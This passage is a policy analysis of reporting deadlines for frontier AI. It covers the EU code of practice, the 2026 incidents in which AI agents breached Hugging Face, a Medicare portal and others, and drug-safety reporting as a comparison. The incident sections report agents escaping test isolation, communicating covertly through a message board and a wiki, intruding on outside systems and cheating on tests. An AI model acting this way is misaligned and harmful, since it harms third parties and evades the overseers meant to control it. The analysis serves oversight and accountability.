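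A company covered by both laws would usually have to prepare its New York report first, since that report would be due 12 days before California's if both clocks started at once. But New York's clock starts when the company makes a determination, so the company could postpone the deadline by delaying that determination. Anthropic's 30-day rule for internal models has the same weakness. A deadline that ran from the first credible evidence would be harder to postpone, but it would produce more false alarms.

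Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. If auditors can see internal records, they could check the facts that trigger the other reporting deadlines, such as when staff first learned of an incident or whether an update met the company's own test for a substantial modification. But they might not discover a missing report until almost a year after it was due, so the audits would do more to discourage companies from missing deadlines than to get the information out in time.

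## The EU code of practice: a model report that must be kept up to date

California requires a new report when a developer has "substantially modified" a model, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one mainly when the developer's reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable no longer hold.

The code sets out how companies can meet some broad duties in the EU's AI Act. Companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The Commission's *General FAQ* says signatories may rely on the code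 to show that they comply with the Act. Other companies must show this another way. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

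### The report due at release

The deadlines are in the code's safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. Under Commitment 7, a signatory must write a Model Report before placing a model on the EU market. By the day of release, the signatory must give the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models (Measure 7.7). The report must be unredacted unless national security law requires redactions.

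Measures 7.1 to 7.5 list what the model report must contain. The most important part is a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable. The signatory must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail (Measure 7.2). The report must also include test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, and the signatory's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

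A signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report without delay and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the justification but can leave out the test results. This eases the rush before a launch, but the AI Office may have the company's justification without most of the evidence for up to three weeks.

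### When the justification no longer holds

Measure 7.6 requires an update when a signatory has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification "has been materially undermined". The code gives five examples:

- One of the conditions the company listed in advance has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances (what its tools and access allow it to do) have changed materially, for instance through more training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
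- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- Outside developments, such as much better testing methods, suggest that the old assessment is wrong.

If the company is deliberately changing the model, it must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before offering the changed version on the market. Otherwise, it should finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the problem. The company must give the AI Office the update within five business days of approving it internally.

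These grounds are broader than those in Anthropic's off-cycle rule, which applies only to more capable or riskier models. If a company's argument relies on a filter and the filter stops working, the argument fails even though the model hasn't changed. The fourth ground also covers other companies' models. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, another signatory might have had to update its report if it had relied on a similar isolated test environment.

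### The six-month update and its exceptions

For models among a signatory's most capable on the market, Measure 7.6 also requires an updated report "at least every six months". The signatory can skip it in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report or update.
- The company will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
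- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk the company has identified.

A model qualifies as similarly safe or safer (Appendix 2.2) only if it scores no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk, and nothing else suggests it is riskier. The reference model must either have gone through the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the code came out.

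The code would have settled much of the dispute over whether GPT-4.1 was a "frontier" model, because a weaker model still needs a Model Report if it meets the Act's definition of systemic risk. But if the model qualifies as similarly safe, the company need not update the report every six months, hire outside evaluators or publish a summary, so the public might see none of what the company reports to the AI Office.

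A company can apparently use each fully assessed model as the reference for the next one, so small increases could add up, as they can under Anthropic's off-cycle rule. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring companies to keep the same reference model for a year.

### Lighter tests and the framework review

Measures 1.1 and 1.2 require signatories to set trigger points in their safety frameworks and run lighter tests, such as automated ones, whenever they reach them, so that they notice if a justification has failed. Signatories can define the points by time, training compute, stage of development, the number of users or the tools available to the model. If the results are worrying, they must test more thoroughly or carry out a full assessment.

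These tests apply throughout a model's life, including before release, so they could catch a dangerous ability while only staff can use the model. But they don't by themselves require a report to the AI Office. The company also chooses the trigger points, though it must justify them in its framework.

A signatory must review its framework every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its own compliance with it, "has been or will be materially undermined" (Measure 1.3). The review must cover any failures to follow the framework since the last review and whether the framework will be adequate for the next 12 months. The signatory must send the AI Office any new version, unredacted, within five business days of approval (Measure 1.4). Each new version must include a changelog describing how and why the framework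 changed, whereas California's law requires only a justification of changes.

### Incident deadlines

Measure 9.3 sets a different deadline for each type of harm:

| Harm to which the model contributed | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
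| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Each period starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model contributed, so the company cannot wait until it is certain. Exceptional circumstances can excuse a delay. The shorter periods for infrastructure and cyberattacks make sense if the harm is still spreading, because a quick warning can help other potential victims.

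The initial report covers basic facts such as the dates, the harm and the company's response. An analysis of the root cause can come later. The company must send an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. *EU AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting a serious incident, so companies have some room to decide that an event does not qualify.

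A near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, has no deadline of its own. It can still require a new Model Report if it undermines the company's justification.

### A new tool, a better test and six months

Suppose a signatory places a model called R on the EU market on Monday 1 March 2027. The Model Report is due that day. If the AI Office accepts an interim report, the full one is due by 22 March. The company argues that R poses an acceptable risk of cyberattacks because it cannot complete a simulated attack on a corporate network and can run programs only in an isolated environment. The company lists success in a simulated attack as a condition that would invalidate this argument.

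The company then builds a tool that lets R run programs on customers' servers, and plans to release it on 3 May. The tool removes the second reason, so the company must complete a full assessment and update the report before that date. If its managers approve the update on Friday 30 April, the company must get it to the AI Office by 7 May, four days after the release. A tool that only looked up the weather would probably not affect the argument, so the company could release it without updating the report.

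On 14 June outside researchers publish a better elicitation method, a way to draw out more of a model's full ability in tests. R has not changed, but the company's evidence that R fails at simulated attacks is now weaker. A material improvement in testing methods is one of the code's examples of grounds for an update, so the company can't refuse to update the report just because the model is the same. It could argue that the improvement is not material.

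The code sets no fixed date for this update. It treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most tests (Appendix 3.4), which would take the company to 12 July. If the company approved the update on 30 July, the AI Office would have to receive it by 6 August. If the new tests showed R completing attacks, then besides writing a new report, the company would have to make the risk acceptable again under Measure 4.2, for instance by restricting access to R or withdrawing it.

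If each update restarts the six-month period, which is the natural reading of the code, the next one is due in early February 2028. If the company had decided that neither the tool nor the new method was material, it would have to update the report by 1 September 2027, six months after the original. It could not claim that R was unchanged, because the tool had changed R's affordances. It could skip the update if it was going to release a more capable model within a month. If that launch then did not happen, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, the exception would presumably lapse and the update would already be late.

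### How closely the updates follow the risk

A rule based on the reasoning suits R better than one based on version numbers. A version rule would have missed the June discovery, which came with no new version, and might have required a report on the weather tool. The reasoning-based rule also covers gradual changes, because the company must compare the current model with the argument in its last report, however small each step has been.

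The rule, like the decision tree that Delaney and colleagues proposed for internal models, works only if the argument is specific enough to be proved wrong. But the AI Office sees the whole argument at release and can object if it is vague, and the required list of conditions makes vagueness easier to spot.

A larger weakness is that the company has to notice the problem. A signatory must monitor its models after release and give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions, including those with the fewest safeguards (Measure 3.5). If evaluators follow its disclosure procedure, the company can block publication for at most 30 business days after it learns of their findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. Once a finding is public, the company can hardly deny knowing about it, and outsiders have a date from which to judge whether an update took a reasonable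 time, which they lack for problems that only staff can see.

The six-month update is supposed to catch what the company misses, but the first exception leaves a gap. Suppose the company had never released its tool and had overlooked the new elicitation method. It could say in September that R's capabilities had not changed since March, and owe no update, because R arguably already had the abilities that the method revealed. A company can therefore skip the scheduled update if its model hasn't changed, even when knowledge about the model has. Limiting the exception to cases where testing methods and use are also unchanged would close most of this gap.

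The opposite objection is that the six-month rule diverts safety researchers into redundant paperwork, and that companies should update reports only after a major shift in risk. This is somewhat persuasive for a stable model, but the exceptions cover many such cases, and a signatory can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. The remaining work seems reasonable for a company's most capable models, because without a fixed date, updates would depend entirely on the company recognising that the risk had shifted.

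A six-month interval is also less worrying for a report on one model than for a report on a whole company. If task length doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold in six, but much of that growth comes from new models, which need their own reports at release. "Within a reasonable amount of time" is a weaker deadline, because it could allow a company several weeks or several months to update a report after learning that its argument had failed. A 30-day limit, with a short notice to the AI Office on the first day, would leave time for proper tests and make delays easier to identify.

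The code is hardest to apply to models that stay inside the company. According to Delaney and colleagues, it covers internal use less clearly than the American laws do. The code counts a company's own use of a model as "use", and a Model Report must describe how the company has used the model to develop or evaluate other models. But the report is due only when a model goes on the market. If a model never does, the company's use of it might appear only indirectly, in the company's framework or in the report on a later product. Charnock and colleagues add that the code does not specify what companies should disclose about internal deployments.

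### What the public can check

The public cannot see when a signatory submits a Model Report. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks (Measure 10.2), with no deadline. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards if published.

Confidentiality lets a company be more candid about weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, and gives it less reason to turn the report into advertising. But it also means reporters can't notice a missing Model Report the way they noticed that GPT-4.1 had no system card. Every update must already carry a version number, a date and a changelog, so the AI Office could publish the dates and version numbers without revealing anything about the models. Outsiders could then see whether a six-month update had arrived.

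The AI Office therefore has to do most of the checking. In an open letter, three civil society groups, some members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, according to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. On 31 July 2026, two days before its enforcement powers began, the Commission announced 38 more staff for the AI Office. It had also launched a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter had asked for 100 people in the AI safety unit alone. They had assumed that the duties would cover only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the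 Act's computing threshold within a few years.

### Signatories and enforcement

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Anthropic also signed. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, Meta declined, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed. The Act still applies to the four non-signatories if their models pose systemic risk, but the code's six-month rule does not.

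xAI's choice means that it accepted the duty to write Model Reports. If the company placed Grok 4.5 on the EU market when it launched the model in July 2026, apparently without a system card, the AI Office should have received a report by that day, or at least an interim one. Nobody outside can tell whether it did.

The Commission's position was weak until August 2026. By May it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview without getting access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. It can now demand documents under Article 91 of the Act, test a model itself under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient, and fine a company that ignores a request or gives misleading answers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the first binding requests, sent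 in late August. One set concerned security, external testing and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

The questions about monitoring were a sensible start, since the duty to update the report depends on monitoring. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, as dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. The Commission later asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. Their replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

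Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The planned proceedings concern hacks by AI agents during testing, which the sources said the Commission could treat as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If it does, the case may help clarify how far the Act applies before a model is released. No formal step over a late or missing Model Report has become public. Companies may be filing on time, or the AI Office may be handling delays in private.

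## Incident disclosures in 2026: how long each event took to become known

Several developers' AI agents broke into outside organisations' computer systems in 2026. These incidents are a good test of event triggers because each has up to four dates to compare: when it happened, when the developer discovered it, when the developer told the affected organisation or a government, and when the public found out. A reporting deadline can shorten the delay after discovery but not the delay before it, which depends on how well the developer monitors its agents.

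### Hugging Face: ten days

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, during an internal test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led its staff to investigate, and the next day they connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face and, on 21 July, the public.

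Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The company had also gone to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face warned the public four days before OpenAI realised that its own models had carried out the attack.

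Once OpenAI had made the connection, it reported quickly. Its full technical report followed on 26 August, 36 days after the first announcement.

### Medicare: 97 days

Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in California), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents released to the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August.

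OpenAI emailed the Australian government at 2.42 am on 10 September, using an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the government's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026).

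The news took more than half of the two weeks between the email and the announcement to get from one part of the government to another. A reporting rule that sets a deadline but names no recipient would allow this to happen again, because OpenAI could have met even a strict deadline by sending the same email to the same inbox.

### The gaps compared

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained access to three outside organisations, starting in April. Meta disclosed a case in August, and Google confirmed an incident from May around the third week of September.

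| Incident | Days before discovery | Days from discovery to notice | Days from notice to public | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 | 1 at most | 1 at most | 10 |
| Medicare portal | 54 at most | 29 at least | 14 | 97 |
| Anthropic's earliest case | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 91 to 120 |
| Google | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | About 111 to 141 |

The Medicare row uses Australian dates. The Hugging Face total would be five days if counted to the victim's own announcement. For Anthropic and Google, the starting month and disclosure date give the total delay but not how much of it came before discovery.

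In the Medicare case, over half of the 97 days had passed before OpenAI had a record of the breach. If a law had required notice within five days of discovery, Services Australia would have heard on about day 59 instead of day 83. The portal would still have been open for nearly two months to anyone else who found the same weakness.

Better monitoring seems to help more. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in training in real time, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. He said this had allowed OpenAI to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The Medicare notice took 83 days, though the faster notice is a single case and the account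 of it is OpenAI's own.

### When a company has "discovered" something

The figure of nine days before discovery in the Hugging Face case is generous to OpenAI, because in late May one of its teams had already seen agents posting to one another on a message board and breaking the rules by reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

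If a law had counted the team's observation as discovery and required a report within 15 days, the reporting period would have started on 31 May and ended on 15 June, 26 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. A regulator might have asked why agents that were supposed to be isolated could talk to each other, and OpenAI's leaders would then have had to find out.

The difficulty is that, by OpenAI's account, nobody outside the company had been harmed in May. Agents often look for shortcuts in their tests, and a duty to report every instance would make the important ones harder to notice. A more workable rule would start the reporting period when any employee has evidence that a model's isolation has been broken, since that is rarer and more serious than ordinary cheating on a test. It would also stop a company from arguing that it discovered the break only when the right manager heard about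 it.

Most of the Medicare delay, by contrast, occurred because nobody was looking for a breach. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed old records after the Hugging Face attack. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. Anthropic also searched hundreds of millions of transcripts after that attack and found no breaches of Australian government websites.

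More cases are likely to come out this way. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that OpenAI is checking its agents' activity back to November 2025. By early October it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. If the review found a November 2025 breach in October 2026, the breach would have gone undiscovered for at least ten months, and OpenAI could still meet every deadline counted from discovery.

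Victims can't be relied on to detect these incidents themselves. Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days, but Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach at Services Australia might never have become known without OpenAI's email. An organisation that runs a public statistics portal is less likely to detect an AI agent than a technology company.

### Who decides that an incident counts

OpenAI's agents also left roughly 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki, which they had turned into a message board. OpenAI acknowledged this on 5 September, after a press report, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Its leaders had reportedly known for weeks.

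OpenAI said it had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment similar to others it had already shared, but had handled the Hugging Face event as a security incident. In a post that Gizmodo quoted, the company wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for when and how it shares misalignment incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objects that OpenAI had already signed the EU code of practice, which has reporting deadlines, but concedes that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories.

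That concession means OpenAI may have broken no rule by staying silent. The wiki incident did little measurable damage. A researcher or regulator would still want to know about it, because it showed agents communicating without permission through an outside website, as they had done on OpenAI's own systems before the attack on Hugging Face. An event trigger based on harm will usually miss such a warning, and one based on unusual behaviour would leave the developer to decide what is unusual.

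Judgement also caused delay in the Medicare case, even though nobody disputed that it was a breach. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so had looked for a technical contact instead of calling a minister. Both reasons are ordinary and neither suggests that OpenAI meant to hide the breach, but the resulting delay lasted at least 29 days.

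A written procedure doesn't prevent this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covered triage, investigation and external reporting of critical safety incidents in May 2026, a month before the agent entered the Medicare portal.

### Which incidents a legal deadline could have covered

In the summer of 2026, California's 15-day deadline and the EU code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches were in force, but New York's 72-hour rule was not.

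The Hugging Face attack is the incident most likely to fall under both the EU and California reporting rules. Counting from 20 July, the EU deadline would have been 25 July and California's 4 August. OpenAI had gone public before either date, so it had no obvious reason to miss them. It is less clear whether OpenAI had to file. Under California's narrow definition, the attack would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. In the EU, OpenAI could argue that the model mainly responsible was a research model it never put on the market. However, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had its own system card, also copied some private data from Hugging Face, which weakens that argument.

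Counted from 12 August, the corresponding deadlines for reporting the Medicare breach would have been 17 August in the EU and 27 August in California. OpenAI emailed Services Australia two weeks after the California deadline. But the breach probably fell outside California's definition, since it involved statistics and, according to OpenAI, no patient records. The EU might also see little reason to claim authority over an internal model that entered an Australian website.

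Even if both rules had applied, neither would have required OpenAI to tell Australia, because the reports go to an office in California or Brussels. Australia had no AI reporting duty of its own, although Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* says the government is considering one for AI-related cybersecurity incidents. A rule that sets a deadline for telling a regulator also needs a separate deadline for telling the victim, who is usually the one able to fix the vulnerability.

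The filings are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether or when developers reported each of the year's incidents, including those at Anthropic, Meta and Google.

### What developers promised afterwards

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, 11 days after acknowledging the wiki incident, along with six reports on worrying behaviour from the previous six months. The company can now publish a case before it has a full explanation or a fix, which should shorten some delays.

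According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI ammette*, the framework sorts cases into three levels: those ready to disclose, those that need a minor investigation, and those that get an extended investigation because they involve third parties or serious risks. An internal safety group settles disagreements, and senior management decides any that the group can't settle. TecnoAndroid mentions no time limit for any level.

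This puts the slowest process where outsiders most need speed, the reverse of the EU code's deadlines. OpenAI has a fair reason to be cautious about publishing, since a public report can point attackers to a weakness the victim hasn't fixed. None of the six reports concerned Medicare, for example, and Services Australia had confirmed its weakness only the day before they came out. That reason doesn't apply to telling the victim privately, so a framework could set a short deadline for private notice and leave publication until later.

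At the Australian hearing on 6 October, Kwon opened with an apology and said that OpenAI should have informed the affected parties much sooner. He promised that the company would now notify them straight away, "even with partial information", and work out the details with them. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure because it would set clear expectations.

Nine days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, put the promise differently. He said the company contacts an affected organisation immediately "when we're confident that we've identified something". The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* reports that he committed to no timeline and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

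The two statements are consistent if OpenAI needs to be confident only that something happened, not how or why. But a company can take weeks to become confident, which is close to what happened with Medicare. The EU code's test of reasonable suspicion leaves less room for such a delay.

Lehane reasonably pointed out that some governments want a deep analysis before they hear anything and others want to know at once, so a developer working in many countries can't satisfy all of them with the same approach. An early notice followed by updates would suit most of them. It would also produce some false alarms, and an agency that receives many of these may start to take as long to read them as Services Australia took to read its inbox.

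OpenAI also lets organisations identified in its review decide whether to be named publicly, and otherwise publishes only a general account. This protects victims and probably makes them more willing to cooperate, but outsiders can't always match a published account to a particular incident or work out how long the notice took.

Anthropic made a narrower commitment in October, signing an agreement with Singapore that includes technical exchanges on incident response.

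### Would a quarterly report have been faster?

A report covering each calendar quarter and published 30 days after the quarter ends would have included the attack on Hugging Face on 30 October, 101 days after OpenAI announced it. The same report would have included the wiki, nearly eight weeks after the press reported it.

A periodic report would also have disclosed the Medicare breach later, 36 days after Albanese's announcement. The public learned of the breach 43 days after OpenAI recorded it, so a report with a 30-day lag would have been faster only if its coverage date had fallen within 13 days of that record. With coverage dates 91 days apart, the chance of that is about one in seven. Because of the lag, the report could not have come out before OpenAI emailed the government, which took 29 days.

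Quarterly reporting would most likely have sped up disclosure in Google's case. If Google knew about its May incident by the end of June, a quarterly report would have revealed it on 30 July, about seven weeks before the company confirmed it. If Google found out later, the report would have helped less or not at all. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, the day a second-quarter report would have been due, so the report would not have revealed them sooner. It could have matched that date only if Anthropic knew about the incidents by the end of June, and Anthropic may have found them after the attack on Hugging Face in July.

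A quarterly rule could do more if it required developers to search for incidents as well as report them. The agent entered the Medicare portal 11 days before the end of the second quarter. If OpenAI had searched that quarter's records in July and published on July 30, Australia would have learned of the breach 13 days before OpenAI recorded it and eight weeks before the prime minister announced it. Asking every team for a list of incidents at the end of June might also have brought the late-May observations to the right leaders before the agents reached Hugging Face.

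The search would be expensive. OpenAI said its review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. A month at that rate would cost over $15 million, although one quarter's records should take less time to search than the eleven months of records OpenAI is reviewing. Smaller developers would have fewer records but also less money to spend on searching them.

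A routine check in July, using OpenAI's earlier monitoring tools, might have missed the Medicare breach. OpenAI later improved those tools with what it had learned from the Hugging Face attack and used them to search its old records. This is a reason to search old records again whenever the tools improve, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did after July, although no rule required it.

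## Medicines: urgent reports on single cases and periodic reports on the whole record

Drug regulators have used both event deadlines and calendar deadlines for decades. A company that sells a medicine in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days about any reaction that is both serious and unexpected. It must report the other reactions at fixed intervals. In the EU and elsewhere, companies must also use the periodic report to weigh the drug's benefits against its risks, based on everything known so far.

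### Why medicines have two deadlines

Companies have limited knowledge of a drug when it first goes on sale. Trials involve a limited number of patients, often leave out people who are at higher risk or take other drugs, and monitor patients more closely than doctors do in ordinary practice, according to *ICH guideline E2C (R2) on periodic benefit-risk evaluation report (PBRER)* (2013). This is the European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) edition of an international standard from ICH, the body through which regulators and drug companies agree on common technical rules.

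Some reactions are also too rare to show up in a trial. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of producing even one case. Once 300,000 people have taken the drug, there will be about 30 cases.

The guideline therefore calls for prompt analysis of important findings and periodic analysis of the accumulated data. An unexplained liver failure in a healthy young patient may need action within days. Other harms can be detected only by comparing rates. Suppose 100,000 people take a drug that raises their yearly risk of a heart attack from 1% to 1.5%. About 1,500 of them will have a heart attack that year, about 500 because of the drug. Nobody can tell which 500 by reading the reports one at a time, but the excess is visible when the total is compared with the 1,000 or so expected without the drug.

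### The 15-day report

The US rule, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, is in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). It defines a serious reaction as one that causes death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or that may need treatment to prevent one of these. A reaction is unexpected if the drug's current label does not list it, or if it is more severe or more specific than the label indicates. For instance, the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes.

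This makes "unexpected" a much firmer trigger than it sounds, because it depends on a document and not on whether anyone at the company was surprised. The FDA can compare a case with the label to see whether the deadline applied. Nobody can check "significantly more capable", the phrase in Anthropic's off-cycle rule, this way. An AI law could similarly count any severe behaviour as unexpected if the model's latest system card does not describe it. Companies would then be tempted to list every conceivable behaviour in the card. The FDA can resist this because it approves drug labels, but nobody approves system cards.

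The 15 days start when the company receives the information. The company does not need to believe that the drug caused the reaction, and reporting is not an admission that it did. After reporting, the company must investigate promptly and send any new information within another 15 days. These provisions remove most of the reasons for waiting that OpenAI gave after the Medicare breach, because a company can report a case it does not yet understand without conceding anything.

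A distributor or other firm named on the label can pass a case to the company that holds the approval instead of reporting it to the FDA. The firm has five days to do so, and the company then has 15 days from receiving the case to report it. The FDA may therefore receive the report up to 20 days after the first firm learned of the case.

The rule is less strict about studies done after approval. A case from such a study needs an urgent report only if the company concludes there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. Many people in drug studies are already ill, and without this filter the FDA would receive many urgent reports about the illness instead of the drug.

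US regulators have narrowed the urgent category over time. According to the FDA's *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations*, which accompanied a 1985 revision, the earlier rules required a report within 15 working days on every unexpected reaction. Under the present rule, the reaction must also be serious. The FDA also used to require urgent reports when a known reaction became more frequent, but it revoked that requirement in June 1997.

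Dropping it made some sense, because judging a rise in frequency usually means comparing one period with another, as periodic reports do. But without it, a company may not have to report a rise until its next periodic report, up to a year later for an older drug. For example, if doctors begin giving a drug to frailer patients, a reaction already on the label could become twice as common without any single case being unexpected.

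Receiving urgent reports also takes work. *Clinical Trial Electronic Portals for Expedited Safety Reporting* (Perez, Finnigan and colleagues, 2016) describes a project on the difficulties that cancer-trial sites have in receiving and managing safety reports on experimental drugs. The project looked at electronic portals, which make reports easier to send and file and can reduce the time and cost of the paperwork, but someone still has to judge whether each case is significant. If the heart attacks in the earlier example were missing from the label and doctors reported all of them, the company would have to send about four urgent reports a day, and the reader would learn little from any one of them.

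### The periodic report

The international guideline recommends one periodic report for each active substance, covering all its approved uses, doses and forms. Each substance has an international birth date, the day any country first approved a product containing it. Companies count forward from this date to set the data lock point, the cut-off for information in the report. Regulators in different countries who accept the same birth date can review the same evidence as of the same day.

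A report that covers 6 or 12 months is due within 70 days of the data lock point. A report that covers a longer period is due within 90 days, as is a special report that a regulator requests, unless the request sets another deadline. These deadlines are two to three times as long as the 30 days that Anthropic allows itself after its coverage date. The report has a section for important news that arrives after the data lock point, so the company can add it without reopening the whole analysis.

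The report gives the number of people who have taken the drug, which regulators need to turn a number of cases into a rate. It also describes any action the company or a regulator took for safety reasons, such as suspending a trial, and any important change to the safety information. It lists each signal, meaning evidence of a possible new risk, as new, ongoing or closed. The company then evaluates the risks and benefits and proposes any changes it thinks necessary.

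Each report must make sense without the earlier ones and take account of all the evidence since the drug's birth date. A reviewer who looks at each half-year separately might never notice a problem that is fairly clear from the whole record. Suppose that, without the drug, 4 of its users would be expected to have a certain kind of stroke every six months, and the company counts 6. Chance alone would produce 6 or more about 21% of the time, so the figure looks unremarkable. If the company counts 6 in each of six consecutive reports, the total is 36 strokes against an expected 24, and chance would produce 36 or more only about 1.3% of the time.

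The guideline's 1996 version concentrated on new safety information. The current version gives more weight to cumulative evidence and to benefits, because a risk that is acceptable in a drug for advanced cancer may be unacceptable in one for hay fever.

To limit the work, a company can reuse sections from its last report after checking that they are still correct, and the amount of detail depends on how much has changed. It can also use some of the same sections in its yearly report on trials of the drug. The check partly addresses the worry that fixed deadlines lead to copying, because copying a section is harmless, and even useful, if someone has to confirm that nothing has changed.

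The periodic report should explain what the urgent reports show when taken together. The US version, for example, must include an analysis of every 15-day report sent during the period. The periodic report is not meant to be how a regulator first learns of an important risk.

### How the intervals lengthen

By default, the European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires a report at least every six months for the first two years after a drug goes on sale, once a year for the next two years, and every three years after that. The drug's marketing authorisation (its licence for sale) or an EU-wide list can set a different schedule, and authorities can demand a report at any time.

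A company that has permission to sell a drug must report every six months even if it has not started selling it. In this respect, Europe's schedule for medicines is stricter than its code of practice for AI, which requires no Model Report for a model that never reaches the market.

The US schedule is more frequent at first, with reports every quarter for three years after approval and then once a year. Quarterly reports are due 30 days after the quarter ends, and yearly ones 60 days after the anniversary of approval. Both cover less than the international report. Except in their analysis of urgent reports, they leave out reactions from studies, scientific journals and sales abroad. The FDA can require quarterly reports again, for instance after it approves a major change to a drug.

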